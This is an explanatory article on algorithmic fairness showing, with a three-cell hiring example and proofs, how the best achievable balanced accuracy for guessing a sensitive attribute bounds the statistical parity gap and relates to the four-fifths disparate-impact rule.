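# How the predictability of a sensitive attribute limits the statistical parity gap

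## Groups, selection rates and the guessing of group membership

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that takes data about a person and returns one of two answers, such as hire or reject. It satisfies statistical parity, a fairness criterion, when two groups, say women and men, receive the positive answer at the same rate. These rates can differ only as far as the data distinguish the groups. No rule that works from the data can favour either sex if the data look the same for both, but a rule can select every man and no woman if the data reveal sex completely. Between these extremes, how well the best possible method can guess a person's group from the data exactly determines the largest possible difference in selection rates, with better guesses allowing a larger difference. This matters most to people who try to remove sensitive information from data before anyone trains a model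 on it, because they can use the relation to measure how far they have succeeded.

### Selection rates and two ways to compare them

The sensitive attribute S is the group membership, such as sex, race or age band, used to compare outcomes. Here it takes the values 0 and 1. For an attribute with more values, such as ethnicity, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) compares each group in turn with the majority group, so each comparison involves only two groups.

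Let Z be the data that the classifier receives, and let g be the classifier, so that g(Z) = 1 for anyone it selects. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the positive answer:

π0 = Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0)

π1 = Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1)

The statistical parity gap is the absolute difference between these rates, |π0 − π1|. The selection-rate ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, so it is π0/π1 if group 0 has the lower rate. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) defines both. Exact parity means a gap of 0 or, equivalently, a ratio of 1. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and group fairness as synonyms for statistical parity, and many papers call this difference the "demographic parity gap".

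Under the four-fifths rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agency plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as a stronger version of the rule. For example, a ratio of 0.9 between two groups' selection rates passes the four-fifths rule but fails parity, which requires equal rates.

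### Three cells of applicants

Suppose an employer knows one thing about each applicant, namely which of three cells the applicant falls in. A cell could be a band of test scores, or some combination of postcode and degree. The two groups fall into the cells in different proportions:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of group 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
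| Qualified? | No | No | Yes |

Z is the cell, and an applicant is qualified if and only if they are in cell 3. The base rates, meaning the share of each group whose true label is positive, are therefore 0.2 and 0.5.

The obvious rule is "select cell 3". It gives π0 = 0.2 and π1 = 0.5, so the gap is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.4, half of what the four-fifths rule requires. "Select cell 2" gives both groups a rate of 0.3, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1, but the employer hires nobody who can do the job. A more lenient employer might reject only cell 1, which gives rates of 0.5 and 0.8. The gap is still 0.3, but the ratio rises to 0.625 because the same gap lowers the ratio less when selection rates are higher.

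The silly rule "select cell 2" shows a real weakness of parity, which constrains what share of each group is selected but not which members. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately selects the wrong members of a group to build a bad track record for that group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that this can also happen without malice, since a classifier may select well in one group and badly in the other because it had little training data for the second.

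Their other complaint is that parity can rule out a perfect classifier. The rule "select cell 3" makes no mistakes, but its gap is 0.3 because the base rates differ by 0.3. How much this should count against parity depends on where the labels came from. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls parity misleading when base rates differ, but suitable when flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy. If "qualified" in the table stood for past ratings by prejudiced managers, the base rates of 0.2 and 0.5 would partly reflect the managers' prejudice.

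Statistical parity compares selection rates across whole groups, regardless of the true labels. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in its place, compares error rates within each true label. Qualified people must face the same risk of rejection in both groups, and unqualified people must have the same chance of selection. In the example, each rule satisfies one criterion and violates the other. "Select cell 3" satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group. "Select cell 2" violates it because it accepts 37.5% of the unqualified people in group 0 (0.3 out of 0.8) and 60% of those in group 1 (0.3 out of 0.5).

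### Sorting by proxy

The rule "select cell 3" uses only the cell, not the sensitive attribute S, but it still selects members of group 1 at two and a half times the rate of group 0. The cell is a proxy, a feature that carries information about S.

Leaving the attribute out of the data is a weak safeguard because other features can be used to predict it. Hardt and colleagues call the practice "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective for this reason. Dwork and colleagues call these proxies redundant encodings. The best-known example is redlining, in which a lender refuses service to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour. The lender doesn't need to ask about race, because an applicant's address helps predict it.

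An address is a single column that someone could notice and delete. Dwork and colleagues worried more about months or years of online activity, in which many entries may each reveal a little about group membership. They cite a 2009 study, which they describe as somewhat informal, that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook. Deleting his own stated preference from his profile would hide very little. A learning algorithm that searches for whatever predicts the outcome can also pick up a proxy that its developers never considered.

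Selecting people by a proxy is as bad for them as selecting by the sensitive attribute itself if the effect is the same. Feldman and colleagues take this to be the core message of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court case against an employer that screened applicants by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both of which largely tracked race.

### Scoring a guess at the attribute

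One way to measure how much a set of features reveals about S is to guess S from them. An attribute predictor, h, is a function that takes Z and returns a guess, 0 or 1. In the example, a sensible predictor returns 1 for cell 3 and 0 for cell 1. Cell 2 is equally common in both groups, so the choice there is arbitrary, and we use 0. This predictor guesses correctly for 0.8 of group 0 (cells 1 and 2) and 0.5 of group 1 (cell 3).

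Balanced accuracy is the plain average of these two figures:

balanced accuracy(h) = ½ [Pr(h(Z) = 0 | S = 0) + Pr(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1)]

The average here is 0.65. Guessing 1 in cell 2 would change the two figures to 0.5 and 0.8 and leave the average the same. A predictor that always returns the same answer is right about everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so it scores 0.5, the level of chance. A score below 0.5 is also informative about group membership, because reversing every guess turns 0.35 into 0.65.

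The balanced error rate, or BER, is one minus balanced accuracy, so it is 0.35 for the predictor above. Feldman and colleagues state their results in terms of BER. (They write X for the attribute and Y for the remaining data, unlike the notation here.) They wanted a measure that standard learning algorithms could optimise and that they could connect to the selection-rate ratio. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all people for whom the guess is right, does not connect to that ratio in the way they needed because it weights each group by its size.

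To see how badly that can go wrong, suppose that group 0 is a tenth of the applicants. Out of 1,000 people, 100 belong to group 0 and 900 to group 1. Their numbers in the cells are then:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group 1 | 180 | 270 | 450 |

Group 1 is the majority in every cell, so the most accurate predictor guesses "group 1" for everyone and is right for 900 of the 1,000 people. The cells still carry information about group membership. An employer who selects cell 3 takes 20 of the 100 people in group 0 and 450 of the 900 in group 1, so the gap is 0.3, as before. An auditor who trains the most accurate predictor will wrongly conclude that the cells carry no information, because its 90% accuracy can be matched without looking at the data.

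The predictor that uses the cells is right about 80 + 450 = 530 people, so its ordinary accuracy is only 53%, compared with 90% for the predictor that ignores them. But its balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.5.

This is because a selection rate is a share *within* a group. Doubling the size of group 1 changes neither π0 nor π1, so a measure meant to track the gap between them shouldn't depend on group sizes either, but ordinary accuracy does. Members of group 0 are 2.5 times as likely as members of group 1 to fall in cell 1, and no cell favours group 0 more strongly. Even so, "group 0" is the more accurate guess for cell 1 only if group 0 makes up more than two-sevenths of all applicants, about 29%. Below that share, the most accurate predictor guesses "group 1" for everyone, however large a gap the cells allow.

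Dwork and colleagues had already described the corresponding form of discrimination as a generalisation of redlining. A firm that cuts off a segment of the population can harm a group that is a minority within that segment, if the group's share of the segment exceeds its share of the population. Cell 1 is such a segment, because group 0 makes up 50 of its 230 members, or about 22%, which is more than twice group 0's share of all applicants. An employer who rejects everyone in cell 1 rejects mostly members of group 1, but still selects group 0 at a rate of 0.5 and group 1 at a rate of 0.8.

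### When someone else builds the classifier

An employer with one finished classifier can find the classifier's parity gap by counting the people selected in each group, so the employer has little use for a predictor of the sensitive attribute S. Such a predictor becomes useful when the person responsible for the data does not control the classifier.

Dwork and colleagues separate the roles of the data owner, who holds information about individuals, and the vendor, who wants to classify them. Their example comes from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report on a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. One of these, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show each visitor, but the network chose what the segments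 would convey about people.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe two kinds of vendor that might buy the owner's data. An indifferent vendor maximises its own objective without regard to fairness, while an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate by the sensitive attribute. The owner often cannot tell which kind is buying, and the buyer may use the data for a purpose that neither party foresaw at the time of sale. Feldman and colleagues consider an outside auditor in much the same position, who has the data but no access to the employer's algorithm. They look for a guarantee that covers any algorithm that predicts any outcome from those data. Such a guarantee also allows the algorithm to stay secret.

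With three cells, the owner could obtain this guarantee by checking every deterministic rule. Each rule selects a subset of the cells, so there are only eight. Four have a gap of 0.3 and four have a gap of 0, so no vendor restricted to these rules can push the gap above 0.3. This approach is impractical for real data, because thirty yes-or-no features already make more than a billion cells, and every subset of those cells is a possible rule. The owner needs a limit that can be calculated from Z and S alone and that holds even for classifiers nobody has written yet.

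## Why the best guess of the attribute limits the gap

Such a limit exists, and it comes from the attribute predictor with the highest balanced accuracy. Write BA(h) for the balanced accuracy of a predictor h, and h* for the predictor that scores highest. Every classifier g that decides from Z then satisfies

|π0 − π1| ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1

The right-hand side is the predictability bound. It is 0 if no method can guess the group from Z better than chance, and 1 if Z reveals the group completely. It depends only on how Z is distributed in each group, not on the classifier or the outcome it predicts.

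### Reading decisions as guesses

The proof is short and follows Madras and colleagues. A classifier and an attribute predictor are both functions that take Z and return 0 or 1, so an auditor can score a classifier's decisions as if they were guesses of group membership.

Suppose first that g selects group 1 at least as often as group 0, so that the gap is d = π1 − π0. Guess "group 1" for everyone g selects and "group 0" for everyone it rejects. This guess is right about the rejected members of group 0, a share of 1 − π0, and about the selected members of group 1, a share of π1. Its balanced accuracy is

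½ [(1 − π0) + π1] = ½ (1 + d)

If g selects group 0 more often, then d = π0 − π1, and we instead guess "group 0" for everyone g selects and "group 1" for everyone it rejects. The balanced accuracy is then ½ [π0 + (1 − π1)], which is again ½ (1 + d).

Either way, a classifier with gap d gives an attribute predictor with balanced accuracy (1 + d)/2. The best predictor, h*, does at least as well, so BA(h*) ≥ (1 + d)/2. Rearranging gives d ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1.

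In the three-cell example, the rule "select cell 3" has a gap of 0.3, so its decisions have a balanced accuracy of 0.65 as a guess of the attribute. The rule "select cell 1" favours group 0, selecting 0.5 of group 0 and 0.2 of group 1, so its decisions must be reversed before they are used as a guess. The reversed decisions are correct for 0.5 of group 0 and 0.8 of group 1, which again gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

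This argument holds whatever the true label is and however g was produced, provided that g depends on Z and on nothing else that bears on the group. If an employer knows the applicants' cells but also looks at their photographs, the decisions depend on more than the cells, and a bound calculated from the cells does not cover them.

### Finding the best predictor

Let p0(z) be the share of group 0 whose data take the value z, and p1(z) the same share for group 1. The balanced accuracy of any predictor is then a sum over the possible values:

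BA(h) = ½ Σ [p0(z)·(1 − h(z)) + p1(z)·h(z)]

A value z contributes p0(z) to the sum if the predictor guesses 0 there, and p1(z) if it guesses 1. The guess at one value has no effect on the contribution of any other, so the best predictor simply takes the larger contribution each time. In other words, h* guesses the group in which z is more common, and

BA(h*) = ½ Σ max(p0(z), p1(z))

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for data that fall into a finite number of cells. For continuous data, densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. The three cells give ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.65, so the predictability bound is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. This equals the largest gap among the eight possible rules, though the calculation doesn't involve any of them.

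*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes the same predictor using probabilities that a standard model can estimate. The predictor guesses "group 1" when Pr(S = 1 | Z = z) is at least Pr(S = 1), so the threshold is group 1's share of the whole population, not one half. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group 1, so the threshold is 90%. Cell 1 is 78% group 1, so the right guess there is "group 0". Cell 3 is 96% group 1, so the right guess is "group 1". Cell 2 is exactly 90% group 1, which is a tie.

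### The same number as a distance between distributions

The predictability bound equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance, TV for short, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Here an event is a set A of possible data values, such as "cell 3" or "cell 1 or cell 2", and

TV = max over A of |Pr(Z ∈ A | S = 0) − Pr(Z ∈ A | S = 1)|

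To see why the two numbers agree, start with the set of all values that are more common in group 1. Adding any other value to this set, or dropping one of its members, cannot increase the difference. Both groups' shares add up to 1, so group 1's surplus on this set equals group 0's surplus on the remaining values, and each surplus is half of the total absolute difference:

TV = ½ Σ |p0(z) − p1(z)|

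The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. If we apply this to every term of Σ max(p0(z), p1(z)), the sum is 1 + TV. So BA(h*) = ½ (1 + TV), and 2·BA(h*) − 1 = TV. For the three cells, TV is ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3.

The total variation distance also gives a second proof of the inequality, which *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) writes in one line. Let A be the set of values at which a classifier selects people. The classifier's gap is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in A, and the distance is the maximum of that difference over all sets, so the gap cannot exceed the distance. Jovanović and colleagues introduce the distance as "another similar upper bound", but the identity they state alongside it shows that it equals the bound based on balanced accuracy. The balanced accuracy version is more practical, since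 anyone can train a predictor and score it, though the distance is often easier to use in proofs.

### How the result took shape

Feldman and colleagues supplied the central step. They treated each "yes" as a guess of "group 1" and each "no" as a guess of "group 0", which they call the "purely biased mapping", and wrote the balanced error rate of these guesses as (1 + π0 − π1)/2. They wanted a theorem about the ratio of the selection rates, so they did not state a limit on the difference.

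Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, stated that π1 − π0 equals one minus twice the balanced error for any classifier. They also noted that earlier work, including that of Feldman and colleagues, had implicitly assumed that a classifier's decisions predict the attribute better than random guessing does. A rule that favours group 0 breaks this assumption. Its π1 − π0 is negative, so it passes a check that looks only for large positive values, even though swapping its positive and negative decisions would produce a positive gap of the same size. Menon and Williamson call such a rule an "anti-classifier", and the reversal in the proof above covers this case.

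Their identity concerns one classifier at a time. *Provably Fair Representations*, which credits them with it, took the best predictor over all functions of the data to obtain a bound that holds for any decision made from those data. Madras and colleagues then expressed the bound through an adversary, an attribute predictor trained against the model that prepares the data. They set the adversary's objective equal to 2·BA(h) − 1, so its maximum is the predictability bound. *Fair Representation* (2021) refers to the limit on statistical parity as known.

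### A ceiling that one rule always reaches

The bound 2·BA(h*) − 1 cannot be lowered, because a decision rule that selects exactly the people h* places in group 1 reaches it. The gap of this rule is the share of group 1 that h* places correctly minus the share of group 0 that it places wrongly, which equals 2·BA(h*) − 1. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimal adversary as the classifier with the largest parity gap. By the argument above, this classifier is also the best guesser of the attribute, except that its two group labels may be swapped.

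In the example, using h* as the decision rule means selecting cell 3. An adversarial vendor who wants the widest gap and an honest employer who wants only qualified staff would both choose this rule, so reaching the ceiling is not evidence of bad intent.

Nor does a high ceiling mean that a given classifier comes near it. "Select cell 2" has no gap at all, though the cells allow one of 0.3. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give figures from real datasets. They trained ordinary classifiers with no fairness constraint, scored how easily separate models could recover the group from each classifier's internal representation, and recorded the parity gap:

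| Dataset | How recoverable the group was | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census records) | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The two columns broadly move together, as expected if the classifiers used features that differ between groups. But the group was much easier to recover in Adult than in Communities & Crime, and Adult had a slightly smaller gap. Parikh and colleagues conclude that recovering the group does not by itself explain unfairness. A representation may contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal the group, because those features are more common in one group. Cell 3 in the example is such a feature, since it marks exactly the qualified applicants.

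The inequality also requires the best predictor, so a weak predictor's failure does not show that the gap is small. Suppose an auditor's model distinguishes cell 2 from the other two cells but cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 3. If it predicts "group 1" for cells 1 and 3, it classifies 0.3 of group 0 and 0.7 of group 1 correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Using 0.5 in place of BA(h*) would give a bound of 0, but an employer who selects cell 3 would have a gap of 0.3.

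Any predictor h could serve as a decision rule with a gap of |2·BA(h) − 1|, so a predictor that scores 0.65 proves that the data allow a gap of at least 0.3. A score of 0.5 doesn't rule out a larger gap, because a better predictor might exist. Feldman and colleagues' certificate therefore requires an optimal predictor, and Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner who uses too weak an adversary will underestimate the unfairness that a hostile buyer can cause. How close a trained model comes to h* is a separate statistical question.

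The predictor's input also matters. Madras and colleagues point out that the guesser in their proof needs only the classifier's decisions, not Z. If the predictor is given only one classifier's decisions, its best score is (1 + d)/2, which recovers that classifier's own gap. For "select cell 2" this gap is 0, which is correct but doesn't limit the gap for the next buyer, who selects cell 3. A guarantee for all classifiers requires a predictor that works directly from Z.

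### Scores and random decisions

Many models return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a decision. The same ceiling applies to the difference between the groups' average scores. That difference is

|Σ g(z)·(p1(z) − p0(z))|

and with g(z) confined to the range from 0 to 1, the sum is largest when g is 1 wherever p1(z) exceeds p0(z) and 0 elsewhere. The largest possible difference in average scores is therefore again TV, and a yes-or-no rule reaches it.

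The same argument covers random decisions. If an employer selects each applicant by lottery with probability g(z), a group's selection rate is the average of g(z) over its members. Madras and colleagues interpret the continuous outputs of neural networks this way to extend their proofs to them. Given Z, the lottery must be independent of S, because otherwise the employer is using more information than Z contains.

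Suppose a model gives the three cells scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average score is 0.43 in group 0 and 0.64 in group 1, a difference of 0.21. If an employer selects everyone with a score above 0.6, only people in cell 3 are selected, and the gap in selection rates is 0.3. The difference in average scores can therefore understate the gap that results when a later user picks a cut-off. The predictability bound of 0.3 limits both the difference in average scores and the gap in selection rates at any cut-off.

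### More than two groups

When there are more than two groups, Luo and colleagues define the parity gap as the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups. The inequality then applies to each pair separately. To calculate the bound for a pair, one excludes everyone else and finds the best predictor of which of the two groups a person belongs to. The largest of these bounds is the largest parity gap possible for the data, because the best predictor for that pair can again serve as the decision rule. Luo and colleagues test their method on census data with five marital statuses, which make ten pairs.

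Feldman and colleagues compare each group only with the default group, which requires fewer comparisons. That suits the legal practice they had in mind, but it can miss the widest gap. Suppose there are two cells and the default group is split evenly between them. Group A has 30% of its members in the first cell and 70% in the second, and group B has the reverse. Both groups are at a distance of 0.2 from the default group, but the distance between them is 0.4, and an employer who selects everyone in the second cell takes 70% of A and 30% of B. This example is the worst case, because if two groups are each within some distance of the default group, the distance between them is at most twice as large.

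Some papers calculate the gap from covariance instead. For two groups, Luo and colleagues prove that the gap equals the absolute covariance between the decision and S, divided by the variance of S. With equal group sizes, the covariance between "select cell 3" and S is 0.075, and the variance of S is 0.25. If group 0 is only a tenth of the applicants, the covariance is 0.027 and the variance is 0.09. The quotient is 0.3 in both cases, so dividing by the variance removes the effect of group size.

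*FairSplit* (2026) derives a bound of this type for any number of groups. A group's average output differs from the overall average by the covariance between the output and membership in that group, divided by the group's share of the population. The bound therefore depends on the two smallest groups, since dividing by a smaller share gives a larger difference. In the marital-status data, two of the five groups each make up about 2% of people. A covariance of only 0.001 moves the average of such a group by 0.05, and if the two groups move in opposite directions, their averages end up 0.1 apart. A small covariance can therefore be misleading as a measure of hidden group information. The pairwise predictability bound doesn't have this problem, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on group sizes.

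### The version for equalized odds

The argument carries over to equalized odds if one applies it separately to the people whose true label is 0 and to those whose true label is 1. Let BA*(y) be the best balanced accuracy with which anyone can guess S from Z among people with label y. Then

|Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) − Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1, Y = y)| ≤ 2·BA*(y) − 1

where Y now stands for the true label. Madras and colleagues add the two gaps together and bound the sum. Their adversary receives the label along with Z, and the proof needs this, because a classifier may favour group 0 among the qualified and group 1 among the unqualified. The adversary must then reverse its guesses for one label and not for the other. Luo and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps instead of the sum.

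In the example, every qualified applicant is in cell 3, so knowing the cell doesn't help predict S among the qualified, and the bound is 0. Among the unqualified, 62.5% of group 0 are in cell 1 and 37.5% in cell 2, compared with 40% and 60% of group 1. The best guess is "group 0" for cell 1 and "group 1" for cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is ½ (0.625 + 0.6) = 0.6125, so the bound for the unqualified is 0.225.

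The rule "select cell 2" reaches this ceiling, even though it satisfies parity perfectly. A low value of one bound does not guarantee a low value of the other. Parikh and colleagues saw this happen on the Adult data. When they made the representation nearly independent of the sensitive attribute, the parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

A change in the population can also affect the two versions differently. Parikh and colleagues consider a shift in base rates that leaves the data unchanged among people with the same label and group. Suppose group 1's base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as more members gain the qualification, while those still unqualified remain split 40 to 60 between cells 1 and 2. The shares of group 1 in the three cells are then 0.08, 0.12 and 0.8. The parity bound doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while the equalized-odds bounds stay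 at 0 and 0.225. A parity bound calculated on last year's applicants may therefore be out of date even if the meaning of each cell has not changed.

Despite this advantage, the equalized-odds bound needs the true label, so it holds only for the outcome used to calculate it. *Fair Representation* notes that earlier guarantees for such criteria required the data owner to know the downstream task. The parity bound does not require this, so it is the natural choice for an owner who cannot foresee what buyers will do with the data.

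### Processing cannot raise the ceiling

Suppose someone transforms Z into Z′ by merging cells, dropping columns or running the data through a neural network. Any classifier that works from Z′ can also work from Z by performing the transformation first. Every gap possible with Z′ is therefore possible with Z, and the predictability bound for Z′ is at most the bound for Z. *Provably Fair Representations* uses an argument of this kind, which information theorists call data processing. The argument also holds for random transformations, provided the randomness has nothing to do with S.

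Whether the bound falls depends on the transformation. Merging cells 1 and 2 leaves 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 in the merged cell, so the bound stays at 0.3 even though the data are coarser. Merging cells 1 and 3 instead puts 70% of each group in the merged cell. The bound then drops to 0, and no later buyer can produce a parity gap from those data, however powerful the buyer's model. But the equalized-odds bound among the unqualified is still 0.225, and the employer can no longer distinguish cell 3, the most obviously relevant cell, from cell 1. Random blanking, in which the owner deletes each applicant's cell with probability one half regardless of group, halves the original bound to 0.15 because both groups have the same proportion of blanks.

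Once the data owner has lowered the bound, nothing a buyer does to the released data can raise it again. This is the bound's most useful property for the owner. The buyer can exceed the bound only by using other information about the same people, for example by matching the records to a second dataset that contains their addresses.

The same caution applies if the owner's own encoder takes S as an input along with Z, as the one in Madras and colleagues can, because the argument covers only processing of Z alone. Such an encoder may use S to cancel differences between the groups, but it may also write S into the representation. In the extreme case, where it appends S as an extra column, the bound becomes 1 whatever it was for Z. The owner therefore has to recalculate the bound on the representation instead of relying on the figure for the original data.

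## From a difference to a ratio: the disparate-impact theorem

The predictability bound limits the difference between two selection rates, but the four-fifths rule applies to their ratio. The same difference lowers the ratio more when selection rates are low. Feldman and colleagues wanted a guarantee about the ratio because US regulators use it. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) still cites them for the 0.8 threshold when explaining how close regulators want two groups' rates to be. Feldman and colleagues' theorem connects the ratio to the balanced error rate (BER), but the connection depends on how many people the classifier selects.

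### Alice's algorithm and Bob's audit

Feldman and colleagues describe an audit with two players. Alice, who might be an employer, runs an algorithm that decides whom to hire. The law forbids her to use S, and she claims to use only Z. Bob must check whether her algorithm is open to a claim of disparate impact, the US legal term for a seemingly neutral practice that has very different outcomes for different groups. He has the data, including S, but can't see the algorithm.

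The paper assumes that Alice is not secretly using S. It concedes that a lying Alice might be more plausible, but says she would be much harder to catch, and it treats proxies with the same effect as equally bad. But Bob can examine only the proxies in Z. If Z carries no information about sex and Alice secretly hires only men, Bob will find nothing wrong with the data.

Bob works on the principle that Alice's algorithm is fair, as far as he can tell, if he cannot predict S from Z. Two definitions make this precise:

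- S is ε-predictable from Z if some predictor has a BER of ε or less.
- A data set is ε-fair if every predictor has a BER above ε.

A data set is therefore ε-fair exactly when S is not ε-predictable. In the three-cell example, the best predictor has a BER of 0.35, so S is 0.35-predictable. The data are therefore ε-fair only for ε below 0.35.

Let group 0 be the disadvantaged group. A classifier has disparate impact at threshold τ if π0/π1 ≤ τ, where τ is normally 0.8. A data set admits disparate impact if some classifier that takes Z as input has disparate impact.

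### From the ratio to the error rate

According to the theorem, a data set admits disparate impact if and only if S is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable, where β is the share of group 0 that the classifier selects. The "only if" half is correct, and Bob's test is based on it.

Suppose a classifier g has disparate impact at threshold τ and selects group 0 at rate β. Then π0 = β and π1 ≥ β/τ. Read as guesses of S, as in the proof of the predictability bound, g's decisions have a BER of

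(1 + π0 − π1)/2 ≤ (1 + β − β/τ)/2 = 1/2 − (β/2)(1/τ − 1)

For τ = 0.8, the factor 1/τ − 1 is 1/4, and the right-hand side is 1/2 − β/8.

Bob uses this in reverse. If the best predictor has a BER above 1/2 − β/8, then no classifier that selects group 0 at rate β can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. This also rules out a ratio of 0.8 or less for classifiers that select group 0 at a higher rate, because a higher rate lowers the threshold.

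The best BER equals (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the predictability bound, so Bob's condition amounts to TV < β/4. The factor of 1/4 appears because, at a ratio of exactly 0.8, the gap is a quarter of the lower selection rate. Data that cannot produce a gap that large cannot produce that ratio.

| Group 0's selection rate β | BER the best predictor must exceed | Predictability bound must be below |
|---|---|---|
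| 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4875 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.49375 | 0.0125 |

Menon and Williamson add a version that uses group 1's selection rate, π1, instead. For τ = 0.8, their threshold is 1/2 − π1/10, which requires the bound to be below a fifth of π1, the higher rate.

A better predictor than the one in the proof cannot, in general, give a stronger relationship, although Feldman and colleagues call theirs extremely weak and suggest that a better one might. Suppose Z records only whether a person has a certain licence, which 8% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 have. Selecting the licence holders gives a ratio of 0.8. The best predictor of S from Z has a BER of 0.49, which is exactly the theorem's bound of 1/2 − 0.08/8.

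### Why the selection rate matters

The proof can be pictured on a graph with π0 on the horizontal axis and π1 on the vertical axis. Classifiers with the same ratio lie on a line through the origin, and those with the same BER lie on a line parallel to the diagonal π1 = π0, where BER is 0.5. Near the origin, every ratio line is close to the diagonal, so a classifier that selects very few people can have a ratio far from 1 and a BER close to chance.

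del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, turn this into a floor on the ratio. Since π1 can exceed π0 by at most TV,

π0/π1 ≥ π0/(π0 + TV)

The theorem's inequality is strict, but a classifier's ratio can equal the floor. "Select cell 3" does so, with a ratio of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Suppose the best BER is 0.475, so no classifier has a gap above 0.05. At π0 = 0.5, the ratio is at least 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. This lower bound falls to 0.8 at π0 = 0.2 and to 0.5 at π0 = 0.05. The ratio can equal this last bound. For example, if Z consists of a single feature that is present in 5% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, the best BER is 0.475, and an employer who selects the people with the feature has a ratio of 0.5.

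Feldman and colleagues therefore warn that a company under investigation could make discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many members of the protected group without hiring them. This would lower β, and the theorem would then guarantee only a BER very slightly below 0.5.

But this tactic can backfire. Suppose the company hires 20 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men, so that the ratio is 0.8 and its decisions have a BER of 0.475 as guesses of sex. It then interviews 300 more women and hires none of them. The women's selection rate drops to 0.05, the ratio to 0.2 and the BER to 0.40. The theorem now guarantees less, even though the company's decisions predict sex more accurately. Detection becomes harder when both rates are low. For example, rates of 0.01 and 0.02 give a ratio of 0.5 and a BER of 0.495, and Bob would need a large sample to distinguish that BER from chance.

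### Where the converse fails

The "if" half of the theorem claims that predictable data always admit disparate impact. To prove it, Feldman and colleagues take a predictor with a BER of at most ε and turn it into a classifier that selects everyone the predictor places in group 1. For this classifier π1 ≥ π0 + 1 − 2ε, so

π0/π1 ≤ π0/(π0 + 1 − 2ε)

With ε = 1/2 − β/8, the right-hand side becomes π0/(π0 + β/4). The proof then sets π0 equal to β and gets 0.8. But π0 is now the newly constructed classifier's selection rate for group 0, which need not equal the β that Bob started with. If π0 is larger than β, the ratio may be above 0.8.

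Here is a case where the claim fails. Let Z be a single yes-or-no feature, equal to 1 for 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The best BER is 0.475. If β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4875, so the data are predictable enough for the theorem to conclude that they admit disparate impact. They don't:

| Rule | π0 | π1 | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Z = 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
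| Select Z = 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Select everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Selecting people by lottery does not move the ratio further from 1. An employer who wants a selection rate of 0.1 for group 0 could pick one in five of the people with Z = 1, but this gives rates of 0.10 and 0.11, and the ratio is still 0.91. Any mixture of the two values of Z gives a ratio between those in the first two rows, so no classifier's ratio falls below 0.9, whichever group's rate is the numerator.

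The equivalence does hold for one classifier at a time. Del Barrio and colleagues state that a classifier g has disparate impact at threshold τ if and only if its own decisions, used as guesses of the sensitive attribute, have a BER of at most 1/2 − (π0/2)(1/τ − 1), where π0 is g's selection rate for group 0. Menon and Williamson prove the same result. This version is of little use to Bob, because he would need Alice's decisions to apply it, and with those he could calculate the ratio directly.

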